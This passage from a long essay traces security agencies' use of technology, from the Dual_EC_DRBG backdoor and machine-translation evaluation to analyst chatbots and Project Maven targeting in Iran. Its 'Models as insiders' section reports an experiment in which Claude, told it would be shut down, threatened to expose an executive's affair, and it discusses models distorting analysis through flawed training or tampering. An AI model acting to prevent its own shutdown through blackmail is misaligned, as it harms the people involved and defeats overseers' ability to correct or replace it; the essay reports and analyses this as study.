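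In June 2006 NIST recommended four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, although the document listed only two NIST employees as authors. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number *s* means adding it to itself *s* times. This is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from the result.

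If the state is *s*, the generator calculates the point *sQ* and outputs its horizontal coordinate, without the first 16 bits. It then calculates *sP*, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the next state. Now suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They see one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and recover the point *sQ*. Then they multiply it by *d*:

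*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*

This gives them the next state, which lets them predict everything the generator produces from then on. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains that 32 bytes of output are enough. Many systems send that much unencrypted, because some random numbers only label a connection.

A suitable *d* always exists, and nobody can tell from the two points whether anyone knows it. Whoever chose the points could easily have started with *d*. The NSA chose them. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs from released emails how little NIST knew about that choice. John Kelsey, one of the NIST authors, wrote "here's the limit of my competence" in a draft that discussed the generator, and asked for help from industry colleagues or "one of the NSA guys". In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer who had presented the generator, where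 *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. There was a safer way to generate *Q*, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

The NSA later said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST added an appendix that explained how users could make their own points, but it advised them not to. Its certification rules required the NSA's points, so a company that wanted to sell certified products to the government had to use them.

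*On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, a conference presentation by the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson, showed in August 2007 how the back door could work. Schneier's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* brought it to a wider public that November. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, or ever would, and kept the generator in the standard. Most academic cryptographers stopped worrying because they assumed that nobody would use a generator that was thousands of times slower than its rivals and had slightly biased output.

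They were wrong about that. In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that documents Edward Snowden leaked appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its BSafe software. By then, dozens of commercial software libraries included it.

In 2014 Bernstein and several colleagues tested how much damage the back door could do. They didn't know the real *d*, so they replaced the points in four software libraries with ones whose secret number they had chosen. They attacked secure web connections with a cluster of 16 processors. The attack took under three seconds against one version of BSafe, about an hour against another, and up to three hours against Microsoft's library.

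The emails establish that the NSA supplied the points and suppressed a safer way of choosing them. The claim that it did so on purpose rests on press accounts of leaked memos. Nobody outside the agency has seen *d*, so the claim that the NSA kept it is an inference. But no one has offered a good innocent reason for forbidding Johnson to mention the alternative.

NIST advised against the generator in September 2013 and removed it from its draft recommendations in April 2014. A case disclosed the following year showed that outsiders can take over a back door of this kind. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own *Q*, and ran the output through a second generator that should have concealed it, but a programming error skipped this step. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its *Q* with another. Changing this one constant was enough to give them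 a back door without having to design one. Juniper did not announce the discovery until December 2015, and in the meantime anyone with the matching secret number could have decrypted the private connections that customers ran through the affected firewalls.

### The review of NIST

NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) drew on separate reports by seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions openly and hold public competitions where possible. It also said that NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted".

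That last recommendation is hard to follow because a 2002 law directs NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, as NIST pointed out when it released the review. The committee therefore asked NIST's managers to seek changes wherever the duty to consult got in the way of the best standard. NIST incorporated the recommendations into a revised procedure in March 2016.

The review was also narrow. NIST told the experts that it did not cover the NSA's own procedures, and NIST had not conducted a formal internal investigation. The experts could therefore explain why NIST had accepted the generator, but not why the NSA had offered it.

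### The NSA's defence, and what outsiders could check

George, who was technical director of the NSA's defensive directorate, gave the agency's account of DES at a conference that GCN (2011) covered. He said the NSA had wanted the cipher to be as strong as possible because American banks and the government would use it. The agency changed the S-boxes and saw no need to change anything else. According to George, the evaluators did not expect DES to last so long, so they did not provide for a longer key. "We're actually pretty good guys," he told the audience, and he doubted that the agency had been "good enough to sneak things in that you guys wouldn't have found".

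He was right about the S-boxes. His account of the key is hard to reconcile with the agency's own history, in which the NSA pressed for a 48-bit key. When he spoke, Dual_EC_DRBG was still in the federal standard, more than three years after two outsiders found the problem with it.

George defended that generator too, in May 2014, after he had retired. He said that the NSA had wanted it for its own use and had assumed nobody else would choose anything so ugly and slow, and that other users were free to put in their own points. He also challenged critics to generate points themselves and recover the output in real life, and said no one had done it. Bernstein and his colleagues had published that experiment the month before. The first part of George's defence is plausible on its own, but it doesn't fit with the certification rule or with the NSA paying a company to make the generator its default.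 Bernstein and his colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either.

In both cases the NSA assured outsiders that it had sound reasons it could not disclose. This was true of the S-boxes and, on the evidence above, false of the generator, but outsiders could not have told the difference from the agency's behavior at the time. The agency's record on DES may even have made matters worse, because by 2004 cryptographers knew that its last unexplained change had improved the standard.

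Outsiders could check some of these design choices far more easily than others. In 1975 anyone could do the arithmetic on the DES key length, and the critics did. Checking the S-boxes took much longer because outsiders first had to rediscover the attack that the S-boxes resisted. With Dual_EC_DRBG, they could prove that a back door was possible but never that someone held the key to it. A simple remedy was to derive the points by a public procedure that left the designer no choice, so that nobody would have had to trust the NSA. NIST could have insisted on this with almost no effort in 2004, when Kelsey asked his question.

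Secret advice can still be useful. In 1973 the public call had produced nothing usable, and a standards bureau that rejected unexplained changes might have ended up with weaker S-boxes. Demanding an explanation would have revealed a powerful attack to every other codebreaking agency. By 1997 there were enough cryptographers outside government to design and test a national standard in public, partly because they had practised on DES. The case for relying on the NSA had become much weaker, yet NIST's staff still deferred to it on the one generator they did not understand. Developers whose models are tested on the NSA's classified AI benchmark are closer to the situation in 1973, since they cannot see the test at all.

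## Machine translation and intelligence analysis, from 1954 to chatbots for analysts

The NSA judged DES, a public technology, in private, but security agencies eventually tested machine translation in the open. They paid for the early research, lost patience with it in the 1960s, and returned twenty years later with tests whose methods and scores anyone could study. Researchers across AI copied those tests. The public has no comparable scores for the chatbots that intelligence analysts now use.

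### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University arranged the demonstration with IBM. He had worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, and set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials.

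In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs how the program worked. It had a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings and six rules. Code numbers in each dictionary entry determined which rule the machine applied. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the machine used the ending to choose between them, translating *uglya* as "coal" and *ugla* as "angle". No entry had more than two English equivalents, and the rules used only neighbouring words as context.

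The sixty or so sentences suited the program's rules. They were mostly about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, as in "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences like these. But the general sentences that newspapers liked best, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech," depended on dictionary entries written for the occasion.

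Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. But he forecast that machines might be translating important subjects in several languages within "five, perhaps three, years", and he guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration made the front page of the *New York Times*.

Dostert wanted money for more research and got it from the CIA, whose director, Allen Dulles, was his friend. The agency sent Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million after that, all through the National Science Foundation. The researchers spent a few months examining the 1954 program and then abandoned its approach. News of the program also reached Moscow, where a survey of the field later in 1954 prompted the KGB to support its own research. By 1956 a Soviet institute had an English–Russian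 system with 952 English words.

### ALPAC's evidence on cost and quality

In 1963 the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences whether machine translation research was worth continuing. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put federal support over about ten years at $19.8 million, of which the armed forces had provided $11.9 million.

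The main working system belonged to the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which put about 100,000 words of Russian a day through its machine. People then corrected the output and reassembled the pages with their figures and equations, and these two steps made up over 70 percent of the cost. The average document took 109 days, while a government service that used freelance translators promised 50 pages in 15 days.

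To measure quality, the psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, compared six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. He recruited 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read scientific Russian well. Each rated 144 sentences on a nine-point scale for intelligibility, then judged how much the original added to what the translation had told them. The students' intelligibility ratings averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study".

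ALPAC also estimated what an imaginary agency would pay for 11 million words of Russian a year.

| Method | Cost | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine translation with human correction | $400,000 | Fair |
| Contract translators | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| The government's freelance service | $240,000 | Fair |
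| Uncorrected machine translation | More than $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |

Uncorrected output looks like a bargain until the reader's time goes into the sum. It cost $7.63 per thousand Russian words, against $21.60 for the freelance service, a difference of $13.97. But Carroll's raters took about twice as long over it, which ALPAC valued at 80 cents a reader. For *N* readers, the saving per thousand words was therefore

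13.97 − 0.80 × *N* dollars

and it disappeared at the eighteenth reader. One agency distributed 175 copies of about 90 percent of its translations.

The figure of eighteen is uncertain. ALPAC cited a second experiment, in which readers of uncorrected output were only 21 percent slower. At that speed, machine translation would have stayed cheaper for up to 83 readers, and nobody had checked how many of the 175 copies were read. But comprehension in that experiment fell by 25 to 29 percent, a loss the formula leaves out.

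ALPAC also doubted that the agencies needed machine translation. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. No intelligence organisation was asking for more money for human translators, and some witnesses said analysts had no time to read more translations. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended better aids for human translators, better ways to evaluate translations, and support for computational linguistics as a science.

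Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects to several parts of this. The committee printed recent machine output beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and said the older ones were more readable, although the 1954 program could translate little else. Two of the four recent systems were still experimental. The committee considered only the American government's need for Russian translation, and not what businesses or other countries might want. The $19.8 million included work that had little to do with translation, and Hutchins thinks the true figure was closer to $12 million to $13 million.

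ALPAC did not end the research immediately. Georgetown had received no funding since 1963, and a project at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, still counted the CIA among the few American institutions with a translation project. But large-scale government funding stopped for about twenty years. Hutchins concedes that the translations were poor and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical. ALPAC's evidence justified refusing to buy the machines of 1966, but it was a weaker basis for predicting what anyone would ever want from machine translation.

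### DARPA, NIST and the common task

In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne restarted funding for language research at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, by making evaluation central to it. Church and Hestness believe that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time (*A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, 2019). Wayne explained in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) that DARPA was investing to secure technology the Pentagon needed.

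Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania (2020) describe the procedure. The organisers consulted researchers and published a detailed definition of the task before work began. NIST wrote and published the scoring software. Every team received a practice test and the same training data, which made a better score more likely to reflect a better method. NIST held back the final test data until the evaluation so that teams could not tune their systems to it. The sponsor could see each year whether its funding was producing progress.

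Many researchers hated it. One complaint was that it felt "like being in first grade again". Sceptics who shared Pierce's outlook said that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure.

Translation is harder to score than speech recognition because one sentence can have many good translations. In DARPA's 1992 evaluation, panels judged how faithful each translation was and readers took comprehension tests (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993). The 1993 evaluation scored adequacy (how much of the content survived) and fluency (how well the English read). But human judges are too slow and expensive to provide the daily scores needed by a team that changes its program every day.

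### How BLEU scores a translation

In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, an automatic score, with partial funding from DARPA. It compares a machine's output with a translation by a person, called the reference. BLEU counts how many of the machine's single words, and how many of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. A repeated word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so a program cannot score well by printing "the the the". The four proportions are called *p*₁ to *p*₄, and the formula is

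BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*B* is a penalty for translations that are too short, since a program could otherwise score well by printing only the few words most likely to be correct. If the machine's translation has *c* words and the reference has *r*, *B* is 1 when *c* is greater than *r* and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise.

For example, one sentence the machine printed in 1954 was "the quality of coal is determined by calory content", which has nine words. Suppose the reference translation is "the quality of coal is determined by its calorie content", which has ten.

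| Length of sequence | Number in the machine's version | Number also in the reference | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 2 words | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 3 words | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 4 words | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

The fourth root of the product of these proportions is 0.75. The penalty is e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.89, so the score is 0.75 × 0.89, or 0.67 out of 1.

Suppose another program prints "the quality of coal is not determined by its calorie content". The extra word reverses the meaning, but most of the sequences still match and there is no penalty for length, so the false translation scores 0.70, higher than the true one. BLEU's designers intended it for averages over a whole test, where such accidents matter less, and it helped researchers compare systems cheaply. But an analyst reading one intercepted sentence can't rely on a good average to ensure that the sentence is translated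 correctly.

NIST's *Past Projects* shows that the arrangement lasted into the 2020s. An open series of translation tests ran from 2000 to 2015. GALE, a DARPA programme that ran from 2006 to 2011, concentrated on Arabic and Chinese. NIST counted the edits a person had to make before GALE's output was fluent and accurate, which is close to what ALPAC had wanted to know about the Air Force's machine. From 2018 to 2021, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence services ran MATERIAL, which tested whether a system could take an English question, find relevant speech or text in a language with little training data, and summarise it in English for an analyst.

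Outsiders adopted the evaluation method as well as the scores. Church and Hestness recall that few papers on language processing had a section on evaluation in the early 1990s, and that few lacked one ten years later. In 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its main evidence was BLEU scores on a public translation test. Church and Hestness also worry that the field now emphasises evaluation too much, with papers that report ever higher numbers and explain little. Even so, this method of evaluation is one of the clearest precedents that security agencies have set in AI. Defence money paid for it, a civilian standards agency ran it, and universities and companies with no defence contract adopted it because it was useful to them.

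### Chatbots for analysts

Before it built a chatbot called Osiris, the CIA already used conventional AI for translation and to alert analysts out of hours to events they might need to see. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies used Osiris. It worked only on unclassified material that was public or commercially available. It wrote summaries with notes on their sources, and analysts could ask it follow-up questions. It used models from several companies, which the CIA would not name.

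On 7 May 2024 Microsoft announced that it was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud for top-secret work. Bajak noted that the service still needed accreditation, so the announcement did not show that any analyst was using it on secret reports. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, would not say whether the agency used such models for anything important on classified networks.

Officials have since described more ambitious uses. In June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had begun distributing some standardised intelligence products that AI generated without human involvement. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years AI "co-workers" would help analysts draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's standards (Graves 2026, *The Next Counterintelligence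 Problem Is Artificial*). David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that AI could let the agency "triage so much more" of what it collects. He expected analysts to assess scattered information much faster than with current methods, which can take days or weeks (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

None of these statements included a measured result, such as how many errors the summaries contained, how the translations compared with a linguist's, or how often triage discarded something important. Markham's claim about faster detection in satellite imagery concerns a different kind of tool, the one behind Project Maven.

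The closest thing to a result comes from Sable Spear, a 2019 Defense Intelligence Agency operation against the Chinese trade in fentanyl. A contractor, Rhombus Power, used AI to search mostly public data and the dark web, and a generative model to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases. Bajak reported that the operation found twice as many companies and 400 percent more people in illegal or suspicious trade, compared with human analysts working alone. These figures count suspects, and without knowing how many were innocent, nobody can tell how much the software improved the analysis rather than just lengthening the list. Rhombus also says it predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 percent certainty, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that such percentages are reliable.

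Dostert's backers had no better evidence in 1954, but the comparison is limited. His program could translate a few dozen chosen sentences, while current models translate and summarise almost any text, as millions of people can check for themselves. No one has publicly measured how well the models handle secret reports, rare languages and people trying to deceive them.

### Errors that look right

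In Carroll's experiment, average ratings of intelligibility and accuracy rose and fell together almost perfectly, so readers could recognize a bad translation by its poor English and send for a linguist. This result matters more now than it did in 1966 because large language models write fluent English whether or not the translation is accurate. Fluency is now weak evidence of accuracy, and a dropped "not" or a mistaken name can enter a report with no sign of the error in the prose.

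Sourcing has the same problem. A model may cite a real report for a claim that the report does not support, or merge a reliable informant's account with a rumour. Mulchandani said that analysts must be able to establish "with absolute certainty" where information comes from, and he advised treating the models as a "crazy, drunk friend". An analyst can trace each citation to the original, but this takes some of the time the summary was supposed to save.

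Checking citations also cannot reveal what a summary left out. Graves points out that a model which selects and ranks reports limits what the analyst considers from the start. She compares this with the Israeli intelligence failure of 1973. Israel had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war, but its analysts discounted them because they assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority. If one model prepares the morning reading for every analyst, they may all start from the same mistake. Disagreement among analysts protects against this only if some of them still read the raw reports.

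### Searches for citizens

Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the databases too. Staff may search for an American by name or email address only under certain conditions, and the system logs the search. However, a court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for protesters and political donors.

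These rules assume that a person types in a search term. An analyst who asks a model to describe everyone connected with a foreign company may receive a paragraph about an American employee without entering a name. Lawyers could treat the model's own searches as searches under the law, but someone would have to build the software to log them.

Training a model on intercepts, as Israeli military intelligence has reportedly done, creates a harder problem, because the information is spread through the model's parameters. The law may require an agency to delete an American's messages after a certain time, but John Beieler, then the head of AI for the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that no developer could guarantee that a trained model had forgotten one person's data.

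### Models as insiders

Graves argues that agencies should treat a model with access to secrets rather like an employee with a clearance. Her main example is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tried similar set-ups on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail.

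The researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Graves does not expect a classified model to blackmail anyone. She is more worried about a model in a position like that of Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who rose to run British intelligence's anti-Soviet section, where he could influence what his colleagues believed as well as steal what they knew. A model that summarises reports could also influence what analysts believe. It would not have a motive like Philby's, but a flaw in its training or tampering by an adversary could cause it to distort the analysis.

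She proposes a new kind of counterintelligence officer who would record which models had processed which data, recheck the models regularly, and work out which assessments to reopen if a model proved unreliable. A developer that repairs its model still can't recall an intelligence estimate that has already reached the president. There is no publicly known case of such a distortion in an intelligence agency, so the argument rests for now on experiments and analogies with human spies.

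### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, set out the broader problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The title refers to a model whose reasoning even its developers cannot fully explain, used inside an agency that hides its work from the public, often for good reasons. Democracies normally rely on congressional committees, courts, inspectors general and the agencies' own lawyers to oversee what the public cannot see. Deeks argues that AI weakens all of them. A committee member with a clearance may still be unable to find out why the software flagged a particular person. Agency officials may not know either, in which case they cannot justify the decision. Her proposals include having Congress adopt rules for the riskiest uses, modelled on those for covert action, which require the president's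 approval and notice to the intelligence committees.

Defenders of the present system reply that the safeguards do not depend on the tool. Officials insist that analysts will still make the judgements. Agencies already require analysts to cite sources and state their uncertainty in finished analysis. Using a chatbot does not make an illegal search legal, and inspectors general have clearances and can demand documents. Defenders also argue that new rules for every new technology would slow agencies down while their adversaries moved ahead. The objection that models are opaque has a good answer too, because human minds are also opaque. Graves notes that investigators can copy a model, pause it, test it thousands of times and partly translate its internal activity into words, none of which they can do with an officer.

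The reply is convincing for surveillance if the software keeps proper logs. Auditors found the FBI's improper searches because each one left a record they could check against a rule. The reply is much less convincing for analysis, because a summary that omits the one report that mattered breaks no law and leaves no suspicious log entry, and its reviewer sees only what the model included. Reviewers' jobs are also less secure than the reply implies. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

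Deeks's proposed rules, modelled on covert action, suit a few momentous decisions, but a president cannot approve every summary that thousands of analysts read each morning. For these summaries, testing would help more than approval. An agency could give a model old reports whose significance is now known and count how often it left out the important ones, as NIST did with its withheld test data. The agency could keep the test material secret and still report the error rates to Congress, or even to the public.

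## Project Maven and the withdrawal of Google

Project Maven began in 2017 because the Pentagon's drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the early software, then left after thousands of its employees objected. The project continued without Google, and in 2026 a system that grew out of it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day.

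### The drone-video task

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, founded Maven on 26 April 2017 with a short memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). He told a small team to provide software for "object detection, classification, and alerts" in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The team was to deliver in 90-day "sprints" and report to him every month. If the software worked on video, the team would extend it to other kinds of military intelligence.

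People first labeled objects in old footage, for example by drawing a box around each truck. A model trained on these examples could then detect similar shapes in new footage and alert an analyst. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project day to day, said in a Department of Defense article that year that the team would start with 38 classes of objects. American forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia had the software by December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) cites.

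Work's memorandum called for more "actionable intelligence" without mentioning weapons. In a bombing campaign, such intelligence includes the positions of people and vehicles to bomb. Google and its employees later disagreed about whether helping to produce it counted as warfare.

### Google's contract and the employees' letter

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 for 18 months, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a government technology supplier. Executives told staff the work was worth $9 million. According to an internal email that leaked in 2018, Google's share was $15 million and the programme's budget was expected to grow to $250 million a year. Other large technology companies had wanted the job, according to The Intercept (2019). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, was trying to win government customers from Amazon and Microsoft.

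The contract became public in March 2018. According to Fortune (2018), a Google spokesperson said that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also argued that the work would make it harder for Google to compete for talent (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). About a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own, according to The Intercept (2018).

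On 1 June Greene told her staff that the contract would expire in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, 2018). Google therefore completed the work it had already agreed to do.

A week later Google published its AI principles, which an arms control journal covered in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). The company promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. This was less than the employees had asked for. The principles did not clearly rule out Maven, because software that labels video is not itself a weapon.

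The employees seem to have judged the project's direction better than the spokesperson did. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that Cukor had wanted Google to make "a kind of Google Earth for war", a digital map with white dots that an operator could click to get a target's coordinates. She reconstructed this from interviews, but it closely matches the product the Pentagon eventually got.

### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

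Once it was clear that Google would not renew its contract, Cukor called Palantir, a data analysis company he already knew, and pitched the same idea. This led to the Maven Smart System. Amazon and Microsoft also took on Maven work. Google's break was incomplete, since The Intercept reported in 2019 that the company taking over would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

The name Maven now covers both the models that find objects in imagery, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over in 2023, and Palantir's software, which puts their results on a map with other data. Palantir's contract of May 2024 had a ceiling of $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised this to almost $1.3 billion. Spending the full amount would average roughly $255 million a year, close to the forecast in Google's leaked email. By May 2025 the system had more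 than 20,000 users, according to the geospatial agency's director. Manson told Tech Policy Press that every American combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber) now uses it. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which Hudson describes as a way to secure its funding and extend its use.

Outsiders learned less about Project Maven as it grew. Lawfare notes that the project became exempt from freedom-of-information requests not long after the Google controversy. The timing doesn't prove that the controversy led to the exemption, but the employees' protest had depended on people finding out what the contract was for.

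Palantir later added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scanned and summarised relevant documents. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. These accounts conflict, and no public document settles which is right.

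### From sensor data to a strike

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system at a Palantir conference in March 2026. The software gathers signs of enemy positions from radar, satellite and drone pictures, and intercepted communications, and combines them on one map. For a given target, it identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike and proposes a plan, including the direction of attack and the munitions. It can also suggest targets and help rank them. An officer can accept or change these suggestions by clicking and dragging, in minutes instead of hours or days.

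People make decisions at several points, which depend on the kind of target. Analysts may have only minutes to confirm that a moving vehicle is hostile. A fixed site such as a military base is usually a "deliberate" target. Analysts list these targets long before any war, and military lawyers examine them. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers look at each one again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite pictures with old ones. A commander then approves the strike. *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets* quotes a statement from Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

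Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving has little time or no other information. Shabibi describes an early case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software picked out a vehicle that the American observers had missed. The rules required a person to make the decision, and the ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. Two men died, and a third, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers driving home. The Pentagon rejected his claim.

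Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased after its introduction. The number of strikes that used the software is secret, so the increase may have had other causes. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The models may have improved since then.

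The main attraction is speed. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If those 50 people worked eight hours a day, five days a week, the planning labour per strike has fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his figures exclude the earlier work of vetting targets. But a planner can't do much vetting in 14 seconds, so the quality of the strikes depends on how well other people vetted the targets beforehand.

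### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. One strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

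The American military soon suspected that it was responsible for the strike. By 12 March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official who spoke to Michigan Public (2026), and a formal investigation had begun. Its findings were still secret on 26 November, nine months after the strike, although *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) had reported calls for their release in July. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials.

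Most of them blame old information. The school lay within a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on an American target list for years. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a more damaging CNN report, in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency".

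Accounts of AI's part in the strike on an Iranian school have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, as Gizmodo noted, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, who listed overreliance on AI, outdated imagery and staffing cuts among the causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised that investigation in an openly partisan newsletter, but its headline went well beyond the officials' account, in which AI was only one of several causes.

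Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Sankar also denied that AI picks the targets. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* leaves open whether the Claude-powered version of Maven was used there. If Amodei's account is accurate, a developer can supply a model for a war and be unable to find out whether it contributed to one of the war's worst mistakes.

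On this evidence, a model is unlikely to have chosen the school. The site was probably on the list already, and the military has made comparable mistakes without such tools. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The software may still have contributed to the result. A force that can plan 1,000 strikes in a day needs far more people to recheck old entries, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described staffing cuts.

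Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up the same error. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. One obvious feature would be to compare old and new satellite pictures of every target by default, which might have drawn attention to the new walls at Minab. The software to do this already existed, but by Albergotti's account reviewers used it only when they had noticed something odd.

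### What precedent did Google's withdrawal set?

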